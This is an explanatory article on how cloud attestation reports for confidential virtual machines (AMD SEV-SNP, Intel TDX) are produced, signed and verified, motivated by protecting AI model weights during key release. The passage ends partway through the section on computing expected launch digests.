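# Attestation reports from cloud providers to tenants: how they are produced, sent and checked

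## What is an attestation report, and why would a tenant want one?

An attestation report is a signed record of the software that a computer loaded into a protected region of its memory, and of the hardware and firmware that software runs on. Cloud providers, which own and operate rented machines, pass these reports to their tenants, the customers whose software runs on those machines. A tenant checks the report before sending a machine anything secret. Attestation is part of confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. Older uses of encryption protect data only on a disk or in transit.

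Suppose a company has trained a large AI model. It stores the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, with a cloud provider in encrypted form, and keeps the decryption key itself. It then rents a virtual machine from the same provider to serve the model to users. When the machine starts, it connects to the company's key server and requests the key. The machine may be running the company's own serving software on a processor that blocks the provider's access. It may also be an ordinary virtual machine whose memory the provider's staff can copy, or a small program that imitates the right answers to get the key. These look the same over a network connection, and the company can't take the key back after sending it.

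The company can't avoid the decision by leaving the weights encrypted, because the processor needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. Techniques for computing directly on encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for models of this size, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The company therefore bases its decision on the attestation report. It sends the key only if the report passes its checks; otherwise, the weights stay encrypted. This process is usually called key release.

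AI developers care about attestation largely because model weights can be stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the research institute RAND strongly recommends it for models with dangerous capabilities. But locking down a machine is of limited use to someone who can't check that it is locked down. When Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), announced a remedy, it said that customers could already configure a rented machine to shut out their own administrators but had no way to verify that a given machine had that configuration.

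### Hypervisors, hashes and signatures

A provider runs many tenants' virtual machines on one physical machine. A program called the hypervisor starts them and controls their access to the hardware. In ordinary virtualisation, the hypervisor can read and write all of a virtual machine's memory and registers, and so can a privileged employee or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. Providers respond with background checks, access audits and segmented networks. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on the protection in AMD's server processors, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) call these controls administrative because they don't reduce the hypervisor's access.

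A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to remove that power. It is a region of a processor and its memory that the machine's other software, including the provider's, should be unable to read or alter. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory, using a key that the hypervisor never receives, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets scrambled data. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Large models also need GPUs, which have their own memory, so the protection has to cover the GPUs and their link to the processor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead of the encrypted link at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

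All of this happens inside the data centre, but the company in the example is outside it. The company relies on three older cryptographic tools to confirm remotely that the protection is on and to learn what is running behind it.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same result. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, likens the result to a fingerprint of the file. A hash that identifies the exact software or configuration a machine loaded is called a measurement. Changing one byte of the serving software changes the measurement.

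A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attestation report is signed with a private key called the attestation key, which in the designs most relevant here belongs to the processor. The tenant also needs evidence that the public key belongs to a genuine AMD processor and not to a program posing as one. This evidence comes from a chain of certificates, which are signed statements of who owns a key. The chip maker's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the individual chip's key. A tenant who already has the root certificate can check every link below it.

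None of these tools checks whether the software is trustworthy. If a tenant loads an image with a back door, the processor will measure that image correctly and sign the result. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior." Somebody has to know in advance which measurements belong to trustworthy software.

### One report, five roles

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for the whole exchange. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. It defines roles but leaves open who fills them, and it doesn't prescribe message formats.

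Two of the roles act before the machine starts. The company has built an image of its serving software and worked out the measurement the image should produce. It is the *reference value provider*, because this expected measurement is called a reference value. The chip maker has issued a certificate for the attestation key in this processor. It is the *endorser*, because it vouches that the key is in real hardware and that the hardware correctly measures what it loads.

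The rented machine is the *attester*. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes what is loaded into the machine's memory, and this hash is the measurement. The company's server then sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Software inside the virtual machine passes the nonce to the processor and gets back a signed report containing the nonce, the measurement and the firmware version numbers. Because the nonce is new, nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. But the nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the processor may have taken the measurement long before. Birkholz and colleagues also require that the part of the machine that measures be isolated from the part it measures, because otherwise malicious software could falsify its own measurement.

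The report and any accompanying logs and certificates are the evidence, which goes to the *verifier*. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the root, checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the contents with the reference values. Some values must match exactly, while others must fall within a range or appear on a list, such as any firmware version from a certain number upward or any of four approved builds. The verifier then produces an attestation result, which can be a simple yes or no or a fuller set of facts about the machine.

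The *relying party*, here the company's key server, acts on that result. It withholds the key by default and applies its own policy, because not every sound machine should get the key. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains that the relying party chooses the verifier in the background-check model, whereas the passport model requires the attester and relying party to agree on one. The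 background-check model suits a company guarding its own weights, and is simpler if the company runs the verifier on the same server as the key release service. The verifier and the key release service then need no protocol between them, and no third party's outage can stop the company's machines from getting their keys.

So a tenant can fill most of these roles itself. It can be the relying party and the verifier, write the rules that each applies, and supply reference values for all the software it built. It can't easily supply them for firmware that the provider built unless the provider publishes enough to check, and it can't be the endorser for a chip it didn't make. Birkholz and colleagues describe owners who endorse only their own devices, because anyone in physical possession of a device can attack it, but a tenant doesn't possess the hardware it rents.

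Many tenants hand the verifier's role to somebody else. A relying party that accepts that verifier's signed results trusts whatever it signs, even after an intruder has broken into it. Google Cloud lists its own attestation service, Intel's, or "something you've built yourself" as possible verifiers. The AI company Cohere uses Intel's for its encrypted hosting service, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. On a machine with an Intel processor, this makes Intel both endorser and verifier, so there is no additional party to trust. A verifier run by the provider is harder to justify, because confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust the provider. *SoK*, a study of the large clouds by Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), found that most offerings still required customers to rely on the provider for attestation.

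### Who signed it?

The provider's network carries every report from a cloud machine, and on Google Cloud, a cache that Google runs supplies the chip makers' certificates. This does little harm if the processor signed the report. Changing one bit breaks the signature, and a certificate from Google's cache is as good as one from AMD's own server, provided the chain ends at a root the tenant already trusts. The provider can withhold such a report or pass along a genuine one from another machine, but it can't forge one as long as the chip's key stays secret.

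In other cases, the provider's own system signs the report. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* names the company's hypervisor as the root of trust for Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated compartments, and AWS's own certificate authority is at the top of the chain. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* describes a document that the same hypervisor signs for ordinary rented machines. Neither an intruder in the tenant's cloud account nor the tenant's own administrators can forge such a document, but it gives no protection against AWS, which runs the system that signs it. A tenant worried about AWS has to rely on the company's service terms, which promise that its operators have no access, and on an outside firm's review of the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention both.

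Google Cloud makes the same distinction with the terms "hardware attested" and "software attested", and one virtual machine can use both. With AMD's older SEV protection, the processor only encrypts memory. The measurements come from virtual firmware and go into a virtual TPM (vTPM), a software imitation of a security chip, and Google controls both. With SEV-SNP, the processor signs a measurement of what was in memory at launch, while the vTPM covers the bootloader, kernel and programs that load afterwards. With Intel's TDX, hardware-protected registers hold the measurements for the later stages too. A tenant on SEV-SNP who doesn't check whether an attestation came from the processor or the vTPM may be trusting Google for the measurements of the tenant's own software, the part that matters most to the tenant.

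### Whom the tenant still has to trust

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Confidential computing shrinks the TCB, but a fair amount remains. In the table below, the entries for the processor and the provider follow Asad and colleagues, and the entries for the people around them follow NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a blueprint for running confidential models on its GPUs. Asad and colleagues write about AMD, but they judge that Intel's design differs mostly in naming and in details of the firmware interface.

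| Party | What the tenant trusts it for | What the tenant does not trust it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Processors without back doors, safe storage of root keys, sound firmware, authentic certificates | Nothing held back: if the chip maker fails, the protection fails |
| Provider, as operator of the hypervisor | Starting the virtual machine and keeping it running | Readable weights, keys or memory |
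| Provider, as physical host | Refraining from attacks on the running hardware | Drives, cables and powered-off machines, which should hold only encrypted data |
| Tenant, as author of the software inside | Code that neither leaks secrets nor lets attackers in | Not applicable |
| Verifier and key-release service | Applying the right rules and reference values | Control over the rented machine |
| Other tenants, network, storage | Nothing | Anything unencrypted |

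The provider takes up two rows because, in today's clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the design distrusts the company in the first role but trusts it in the second. That trust matters because someone with physical access to the running machine and the right equipment can tap the memory bus or disturb the chip's voltage, and researchers have broken current TEEs in such ways.

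The value of the split depends on whom the tenant fears. It helps a great deal against a rogue administrator or a remote intruder, since neither normally has physical access to the machine. It helps less against the provider as a company, or a government that can give the provider orders, because whoever can order a change to the hypervisor can also send a technician to open the case. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels, which it recommends for models whose theft would be dangerous, require the TEE to include protections against physical attack. But AMD's design relies on the host's physical security to prevent invasive attacks.

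Trust in the chip maker is not split this way. Asad and colleagues write that a deployment "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one." That is probably a good trade for most tenants, because a cloud contains so many people and programs, but a single flaw in the chip maker's firmware then affects all those tenants at once.

The promise doesn't cover availability. The provider can refuse to start a virtual machine, deprive it of resources or switch it off, and no processor can prevent that. A model owner would lose the service, but the weights would stay secret. Side channels, which the promise also leaves out, are more troubling. The virtual machine shares caches and other parts of the processor with the hypervisor, which also decides when interrupts arrive. From timing alone, the hypervisor can sometimes infer data it isn't allowed to read. AMD's current chips can close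 one side channel, in which a hypervisor learns from patterns in the encrypted memory itself, but only on machines where the feature is enabled.

An attestation report also doesn't reveal bugs in the tenant's own code. Serving software that mishandles a malformed request may give an attacker control inside the TEE, and software that writes users' prompts to an ordinary log leaks them without any attack.

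### Three arrangements

The opening example, a model owner on a rented cloud, is the simplest arrangement. The model owner is the tenant, and it wants to keep the provider out. It wrote or at least chose the software, so it knows the right measurement. It also holds the key and decides whether to release it.

Model owners also increasingly want to run their models on customers' machines. A bank or hospital may refuse to send its records to an outside service, and the developer may refuse to hand over its weights. According to NVIDIA, the older options protect either the developer's model, through access over the internet, or the customer's data, through open weights on the customer's own machines, but not both. In NVIDIA's blueprint, the weights arrive encrypted, a key-release service checks the evidence, and the developer never sees the customer's inputs or outputs. The Agentic AI Foundation's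 *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026) starts from the same situation, in which an enterprise wants an AI agent to answer questions over its internal records. Birkholz and colleagues had earlier listed a similar use case, in which a manufacturer ships a model inside its devices and wants to hide it from buyers.

The roles are the same in this arrangement, but the physical host is now the customer, who keeps the machine in its own building for as long as it likes and may be the party the model owner wants to stop from copying the weights. The assumption that the host will leave the hardware alone is therefore weakest here. The customer has worries too, because the model owner's sealed software will read its records. NVIDIA suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules, and notes that cautious customers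 may still ask to review the source code.

In the remaining arrangement, the secret is a prompt that a user sends to a model that someone else hosts. The relying party, which releases the prompt, is the user or a program acting for the user. The goal is to keep the prompt from four parties that, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, could ordinarily read it: the infrastructure provider, the layer of software that runs the model, the model's supplier and Cohere itself as operator.

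Unlike the model owner in the opening example, a user didn't build the software and so doesn't know what its measurement should be. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the host publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone can compile it and get the same binary, and hence the same measurement. Without that, the user can confirm that the host is running the software it says it is running, but must take the host's word for what that software does.

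These arrangements can also overlap. *Tyche* (2025), a research design for isolating software in the cloud, assumes that the user, model owner and provider all distrust one another. Before it sends the encrypted model, the model owner checks a report on the memory that will hold it. The user checks that the model's software cannot send prompts out. The provider also uses attestation, to confirm that it keeps control of its own machine.

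## How does the processor produce the report?

On AMD's servers, a component called the secure processor produces the report. It is a small ARM core on the same chip as the main cores, with its own firmware, and it starts before they do. According to Asad and colleagues, even the most privileged software on the main cores can't read its internal state. The hypervisor can only send it commands and wait for the results.

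While the hypervisor loads a confidential virtual machine, the secure processor computes the launch digest, a single measurement of everything in the machine's initial memory. Later, whenever software inside the virtual machine requests a report, the secure processor copies the stored digest into the report, adds facts about the hardware and firmware, and signs the result.

### The launch digest

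The hypervisor loads the virtual machine's initial memory, even though SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a hostile one. It must pass each page to the secure processor, which records it in a digest. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) divides the launch into three commands. The first fixes the virtual machine's policy and sets the digest to zero. The second inserts pages, and the hypervisor repeats it until the initial memory is complete. The third finalises the digest, and the hypervisor can't run the virtual machine until this is done. A dishonest hypervisor can therefore still start the wrong software, but the digest won't match the one the correct software would produce.

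For each page, a block of 4 kilobytes, the secure processor fills in a 112-byte record and hashes it:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ SHA-384(contents) ‖ record length ‖ page type ‖ migration flag ‖ permissions ‖ address)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output, and ‖ means joining items end to end. The address is the page's place in the virtual machine's own view of memory, so the digest doesn't depend on which physical memory the server uses. The permissions specify what the less privileged software inside the virtual machine may do with the page. The migration flag marks pages that belong to a small program for moving the virtual machine to another server.

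Each hash takes in the one before it, so the final value depends on every page and on the order of loading. A toy version shows the effect with arithmetic that a reader can do by hand. It is insecure and only illustrates the chaining:

new = (10 × old + content + address) mod 97

"Mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97, and the digest starts at 0. Suppose the pages contain 12, 30 and 45, at addresses 1, 2 and 3. The first page gives 0 + 12 + 1 = 13. The second gives 130 + 30 + 2 = 162, which leaves a remainder of 65. The third gives 650 + 45 + 3 = 698, which leaves 19.

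| Launch | After one page | After two pages | Final digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 13 | 65 | 19 |
| Third page loaded before the second | 13 | 81 | 66 |
| Content 30 changed to 31 | 13 | 66 | 29 |

An attacker can easily change the pages in the toy example and keep the same digest. Changing 30 to 31 raises the final sum by 10, so lowering the last page's content from 45 to 35 brings the digest back to 19. Nobody knows how to find such a compensating change for SHA-384. The toy also adds content and address together, so 12 at address 1 counts the same as 11 at address 2. The real record keeps them in separate fields.

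The page size the hypervisor uses to hand over memory does not affect the digest. Even if it hands over 2-megabyte pages, the secure processor measures each one as a series of 4-kilobyte pages.

The page type determines whether the digest covers a page's contents. The secure processor hashes the contents of ordinary pages and of the page that holds the initial register values, which set where execution begins. For other types, it enters zeros in place of the content hash. One of these is the secrets page, where the secure processor puts random keys for the virtual machine. If the digest covered those keys, it would be different at every launch and no reference value could match it.

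Another is the CPUID page, in which the hypervisor lists the processor features that the virtual machine will see. A false list could lead the software into an insecure state, so the secure processor checks the entries in the standard ranges and refuses the page if it finds a dangerous value. The digest doesn't record which values passed. A hypervisor might try to avoid the check by presenting the list as an ordinary page, but this changes the measurement, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* from the Linux kernel project.

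AMD calls another type of page unmeasured. The secure processor encrypts whatever the hypervisor put in such a page but records only the page's type and address. Asad and colleagues describe these as pages that the virtual machine will initialise itself. Software that reads one before overwriting it will read the hypervisor's data.

This hashing would not help if the hypervisor could swap a page undetected afterwards. Once the secure processor has measured a page, it encrypts the page with the virtual machine's key and marks it in the Reverse Map Table, which lists the owner of every physical page and the address where it should appear. The main processor checks this table whenever the hypervisor tries to write to the virtual machine's memory, and blocks the write. The hypervisor can still map an address to a different physical page, but the new page starts out marked as not yet accepted.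 The virtual machine gets an error when it accesses that page, and properly written software then stops.

### How much software the digest covers

In many set-ups, the initial memory contains little more than virtual firmware, the code that starts an operating system. Eisoldt and colleagues consider a digest of the firmware alone insufficient, because it leaves out the operating system and its files. For the company with the AI model, it would also leave out the serving software.

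A technique called measured direct boot extends the launch digest's coverage to the operating system's kernel, the temporary file system that the kernel starts from and the kernel's command line. The software that builds the virtual machine hashes these components and writes the hashes into a table inside the firmware image, which the digest covers. At start-up, the firmware hashes the components it received and compares the results with the table. If the hypervisor puts false hashes in the table, the digest changes, and if it supplies another kernel, the firmware's comparison fails. The digest still doesn't cover files that the machine loads later from disk or the network.

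The tenant can also commit to a digest before the launch. It signs a small structure, the identity block, that contains the expected digest and policy, and gives it to the provider. At the end of loading, the secure processor compares these with the actual digest and policy and checks the signature. If either check fails, the virtual machine never runs. Asad and colleagues consider this useful because a tenant who relies on the report alone discovers a modified image only after it has run.

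But the hypervisor decides whether to submit the block, and it could submit one signed with its own key. The tenant therefore still has to check the report, which contains a hash of the key that signed the block. A verifier that recognises this key can also accept new images from the same signer without keeping a list of their digests.

### Requesting a report

A running virtual machine can reach the secure processor only through the hypervisor. Without protection, the hypervisor could write its own requests. It could put the hash of an attacker's public key in the report data, a 64-byte field meant for the software inside the virtual machine, and receive a validly signed report containing both the company's measurement and the hash of the attacker's key. The company's key server might then encrypt the key to the weights so that only the attacker could decrypt it.

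The keys in the secrets page prevent this. The hypervisor can't read them, because the virtual machine's memory key encrypts the page. In AMD's specification, a request goes as follows:

1. Software inside the virtual machine writes a request containing its 64 bytes of report data, a privilege level and a choice of signing key.
2. It encrypts the request with one of the keys from the secrets page, using a standard cipher (AES-256-GCM) that also detects tampering, and adds a sequence number.
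3. The hypervisor passes the message to the secure processor.
4. The secure processor decrypts it and checks that the sequence number is exactly one higher than its own count. An altered message fails to decrypt properly, and a repeated one has the wrong number.
5. The secure processor assembles and signs the report and returns it under the same key, with the next number.

The hypervisor can drop the message, but it can't read or change it.

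The request includes a privilege level. SEV-SNP lets a virtual machine divide its software among four levels, numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most powerful. A small trusted module might run at level 0 and provide a vTPM, while the operating system runs at level 2. Each level has its own key in the secrets page. Software can request a report only for its own level or a less powerful one. The level-0 module erases its key from the page after it starts, so that an operating system controlled by an attacker can't pose as the module. When the report shows level 0, a verifier that knows the module's measurement can conclude that the module made the request.

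AMD also gives the host's operating system a command for requesting a report on a virtual machine. For these reports, the secure processor fills the report data with zeros and sets the privilege level to a reserved value that no request from inside the virtual machine can produce. The provider can learn what a report on the tenant's machine would contain, but it can't include a nonce or a key in the report.

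### What the report contains

The report is 1,184 bytes long. The signature protects the first 672 bytes, and the rest is the signature and its padding. The table lists the fields that matter most to a tenant. The last column shows where each value comes from, because some values are less reliable than others even though the signature protects them all equally.

| Field | What it holds | Source of the value |
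|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The launch digest | Secure processor |
| Policy | Limits on what the hypervisor may do, including the debug bit | Launch command, which the hypervisor sends |
| Report data | 64 bytes, often a nonce or the hash of a public key | Software inside the virtual machine |
| Host data | 32 bytes with no fixed meaning | Hypervisor, at launch |
| Privilege level | The level that the request named | Software inside, within the limits above |
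| Firmware versions | Four sets of version numbers | Secure processor, though the hypervisor can lower one set |
| Platform information | Hardware settings and the result of a memory check | Secure processor |
| Mitigation vectors | Fixes in force at launch and at the time of the report | Secure processor |
| Chip identifier | A number unique to the processor, or zeros if masked | Secure processor |
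| Report ID | A random number that stays with one running virtual machine | Secure processor |

The source of a field matters because the hypervisor can supply any value for host data at launch, and the signature shows only that it supplied this one. The report ID distinguishes machines that start from the same image and therefore have the same measurement.

The tenant needs to check the policy separately because the launch digest doesn't include it. If a provider starts the same image twice, once with debugging allowed and once without, both reports contain the same measurement. But when the debug bit is set, the hypervisor can use the secure processor to decrypt any page of the virtual machine's memory or write new contents into it. The provider could then read the tenant's data even while the tenant's software runs exactly as built. The policy can't change during the virtual machine's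 life, so if the debug bit is clear in one report, the hypervisor can't set it later.

Another policy bit allows a migration agent, a separate confidential virtual machine that can move this one to another server. AMD counts the agent as part of the trusted computing base. The report includes the agent's report ID, and AMD advises verifiers to check a report on the agent as well. According to Asad and colleagues, a newer bit forbids the commands that let a hypervisor relocate pages. AMD added it after attackers used relocation to learn from patterns in encrypted memory.

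#### Firmware versions and fixes

The report gives four sets of firmware versions because a provider can replace the secure processor's firmware while virtual machines are running. Each set packs several security version numbers into 8 bytes. On AMD's Milan and Genoa processors, these numbers cover the secure processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main cores' microcode. The newer Turin processors add a fifth component and arrange the numbers differently, so a verifier has to identify the processor before it can read them.

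In an example from AMD's specification, a server boots firmware 1.51.1, and the provider then provisionally installs 1.51.21. The *current* version is now 1.51.21, but the *committed* version, the oldest one the server can return to, is still 1.51.1. The provider can go back to 1.51.1 if the new firmware causes trouble. If it works, the provider commits it, and the server can no longer return to 1.51.1.

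The report also records the version at *launch*, which can be older than the current version. A cautious tenant has reason to check it, because the firmware running at launch computed the digest. If that firmware had a serious flaw, a later update doesn't make the digest any more reliable.

The *reported* version determines which key signs the report. After an update, a provider can keep it at the old value for a while so that tenants have time to fetch certificates for the new key. It can never be higher than the installed version, so a provider cannot make its firmware look newer than it is, which would be less safe than making it look older.

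Even so, a new version number doesn't always show that a particular vulnerability is fixed. Some fixes need a further step on a server that was already running when the provider installed them. Sampat, in *[PATCH v5] crypto/ccp*, a change to Linux that this AMD engineer proposed in June 2026, adds a way for the provider to start such a step and confirm the result, instead of having to rebuild the whole Reverse Map Table to be sure. Version 5 of the report gives tenants the result as two mitigation vectors, rows of bits in which each bit stands for one fix. One vector shows the state of the fixes at launch, and the other shows their state when the report was produced.

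The meaning of each bit depends on the processor and the bug, so a verifier needs the right AMD security bulletin to interpret the vectors. Version 3 of the report, the format in AMD's January 2025 specification, doesn't include the vectors.

Platform information covers settings that apply to the whole server. One flag shows whether cores run two threads at once, in which case the threads share parts of the core. Another shows whether the hardware hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. A third shows that the firmware has checked, since the last restart, that no two addresses lead to the same memory cell. The tenant's policy can require some settings before the virtual machine launches. For example, if the policy requires encrypted memory to be hidden, the firmware won't launch the machine on a server where that protection is off.

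### AMD's signing keys

The signature must trace back through an intermediate key to the AMD root key, which is different for each processor generation. The attestation key can be one of two kinds, which differ in where the underlying secret is kept.

The secure processor derives the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) from the firmware's security version numbers and a secret that AMD sets in the chip's fuses during manufacturing. A different chip therefore gives a different key, as does different firmware on the same chip. *Arca* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a design that puts a separate TEE inside each container, describes the general principle as "derivation rather than storage", in which the hardware recomputes a key when needed, so there is no stored copy to steal.

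Tying the key to the firmware version limits the damage from old firmware. The secure processor can derive keys for its current version and older ones, but not for newer ones. An attacker who takes control of a server whose firmware has a known flaw may be able to sign reports, but only with keys whose certificates show the old version. A verifier that requires a newer version will reject those reports. This defence fails if the attacker extracts the fused secret, as researchers have done on one generation of AMD's chips.

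AMD runs an internet service that supplies the certificates. The IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that each certificate covers one physical processor and one set of AMD firmware. A provider with 10,000 processors therefore needs 10,000 new certificates after a firmware update, which helps explain why AMD lets providers postpone the switch to new keys.

VCEK certificates also identify the individual chip, which some providers don't want tenants to be able to identify. These providers can use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead. AMD keeps a separate secret seed for each cloud provider that enrols. To get a key for a server, the provider sends AMD the chip's identifier and firmware version. AMD computes the key material from the provider's seed and that version, encrypts it so that only that chip can decrypt it, and sends it back for the provider to load. If the reported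 firmware version changes, the secure processor deletes the key and the provider has to load another.

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) names a separate intermediate key for signing VLEK certificates. Eisoldt and colleagues write that the same intermediate key signs both VCEK and VLEK certificates, but AMD's account is the one to follow, since a verifier with the wrong intermediate certificate will reject a genuine report. The report indicates whether a VCEK or a VLEK signed it. Software inside the virtual machine can normally choose which key to use, but the hypervisor can disable the VCEK for that virtual machine and leave only the VLEK.

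Asad and colleagues regard the two keys as equally good evidence of genuine AMD hardware at a given firmware version. The VLEK can also show a tenant whose hardware it is, because AMD issues it for one provider. However, servers of the same generation, provider and firmware version share a VLEK, so a thief who extracted it from one of them could sign for all the others. The seeds are also outside the chip, so the tenant depends on AMD to guard them for as long as the keys are in use.

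### Intel's version

Intel's TDX produces the same kind of evidence but divides the work differently. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, a component called the TDX module manages confidential virtual machines and measures each one as it loads. This launch measurement covers the initial configuration and the virtual firmware, and corresponds to AMD's launch digest.

The TDX module also gives each virtual machine four run-time measurement registers. Software can't set these to a value of its choice and can only extend them, which means replacing the old value with a hash of that value and a new measurement, much as AMD's launch digest adds each page. The first register typically covers firmware data, the second the kernel, and the third the command line and other boot settings. The fourth is for events after the machine has started. An AMD report has no such registers, so the kernel has to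 be measured in the launch digest, through measured direct boot, or in a separate record such as a vTPM's.

When software inside the virtual machine requests evidence, the TDX module produces what Intel calls a report. It contains the measurements, the platform's security version and 64 bytes of report data. A tenant on another machine can't check the report, because the module protects it with a message authentication code (MAC) instead of a signature. A MAC is a checksum made with a secret key. Checking it requires the same key, and anyone who has the key can also forge MACs, so the key has to stay inside the physical machine.

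Another component on the same machine, Intel's quoting enclave, therefore converts the report into a form that outsiders can check. This program runs in an SGX enclave, Intel's older kind of TEE, which protects a single program. It checks the MAC and then signs the report with an attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote, and this is what the tenant receives.

The attestation key needs a certificate too. When the provider sets up the quoting enclave, the machine generates a new key pair for it. Another Intel enclave signs the public key with the machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), and Intel issues a certificate for the PCK. The quote contains both certificates. A verifier starts from Intel's root to check the PCK certificate, then uses the PCK certificate to check the attestation key and the attestation key to check the quote.

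AMD's signing key is in a separate core that the server's ordinary software can't enter, and AMD certifies that key directly. Intel's is in the quoting enclave, a program that runs on the main cores, and Intel certifies only the PCK, which in turn certifies the signing key. Because SGX protects the quoting enclave, TDX depends on SGX as well. An attacker who could read the enclave's memory could sign quotes for virtual machines that never existed, without finding any flaw in TDX. To do the same on an AMD server, the attacker would need access to the secure processor, its fused secret or, where the provider uses VLEKs, the seeds that AMD keeps.

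## How does the tenant check a report against its own reference values?

A key server that receives a report must check that a genuine processor signed it and that its contents describe a machine the tenant is willing to trust. Free software can do the first check, which is cryptographic and the same for every tenant. The second check is harder because it depends on reference values that the tenant has to choose and keep up to date.

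### The verifier's steps

Asad and colleagues set out the procedure for an AMD report. Once the report has arrived, the verifier does the following:

1. It parses the report to find the processor model, the chip identifier and the reported firmware version. These determine which certificate it needs.
2. It fetches that certificate from AMD's key service, along with the intermediate and root certificates and the revocation list, which names certificates that AMD has withdrawn.
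3. It checks the chain from the root down to the chip's certificate, including the dates and the revocation list. It also checks that the firmware version and chip identifier in the certificate match those in the report.
4. It hashes the first 672 bytes of the report with SHA-384 and uses the public key in the chip's certificate to check the signature.
5. It compares the contents of the report with the tenant's policy.

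The verifier needs its own stored copy of AMD's root certificate. A root certificate is signed with its own key, so anyone can make one with AMD's name on it and build a consistent chain underneath. If the verifier downloaded the root each time, an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, which documents a product called Contrast for running containers in confidential virtual machines, describes a tenant's tool with AMD's root and intermediate certificates built in. The revocation list has to be current, so the verifier can't store it permanently. If the verifier treats a failed download as an empty list, anyone who can block the download can disable the revocation check.

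The version comparison in step 3 is easy to overlook. Without it, an attacker who controls a server with flawed old firmware could put a newer version number in the report, even though the certificate shows the real one. (If a provider's VLEK signed the report, the certificate contains no chip identifier, so the verifier can compare only the version.)

The checks through step 4 show only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report. An attacker can rent a confidential virtual machine, load a program that steals keys and request a report on it. The processor will sign that report correctly, and every certificate will pass verification.

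In step 5, the tenant rejects that machine by checking the report against its own reference values. The measurement must be one the tenant has approved, the debug bit must be clear, and the firmware must meet the tenant's minimum version. The report data must contain the verifier's nonce, often combined with a key for the connection, and the privilege level must be the one at which the tenant's trusted software runs. Asad and colleagues also advise tenants to consider requiring newer protections, such as hiding encrypted memory and banning page relocation, and to check which fixes are in force. If the tenant uses the host data field, the verifier must compare that too. Contrast, for example, stores the hash of its container rules there.

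Large companies can get these checks wrong. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits lists 28 issues from its 12-week review of a WhatsApp system that runs AI features on users' messages inside TEEs. The firm rated eight of them high severity, including a lack of freshness guarantees in remote attestation. Without such a guarantee, a client may accept an old report on a machine that an attacker has since broken into. Trail of Bits wrote in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that the high-severity findings could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees.

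### An example with four reports

Suppose the company with the AI model has approved two releases of its serving software, with measurements beginning 3ac1 and e07b. It requires a firmware security version of at least 24, and its verifier has just sent a nonce beginning 5d90. These values are invented and shortened. A real report has several firmware numbers, and the verifier checks each one. The four reports below all have valid signatures, valid certificates and a clear debug bit.

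| Report | Measurement | Firmware version | Nonce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | e07b… | 25 | 5d90… | Pass |
| B | 71f4… | 25 | 5d90… | Fail: unknown measurement |
| C | e07b… | 22 | 5d90… | Fail: firmware below the minimum |
| D | e07b… | 25 | 18c6… | Fail: wrong nonce |

Report B may come from an attacker's program, or from the company's own software after a colleague changed one word of the kernel's command line. Any change produces an unrelated hash, so the hash doesn't show which of these happened, and somebody has to find out what the machine loaded.

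Report C describes the right software on a server with outdated firmware. The company can wait for the provider to update the server, or ask for another one. It could also lower its minimum firmware version so that this report passes, but it would then accept every other server with the same flaws.

Report D is a genuine report that answers some other request. Someone may have recorded it earlier, or two requests may have got mixed up. The verifier rejects it either way and can send a new nonce.

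### Computing the expected digest

For report A to pass, the company must have known the measurement beforehand. virtee's *sev-snp-measure*, a free command-line tool, calculates the launch digest that a correct launch should produce by repeating the secure processor's chain of hashes. Its inputs include the virtual firmware, the kernel, and the kernel's temporary file system and command line. The tool runs on the tenant's computer and doesn't need AMD hardware.

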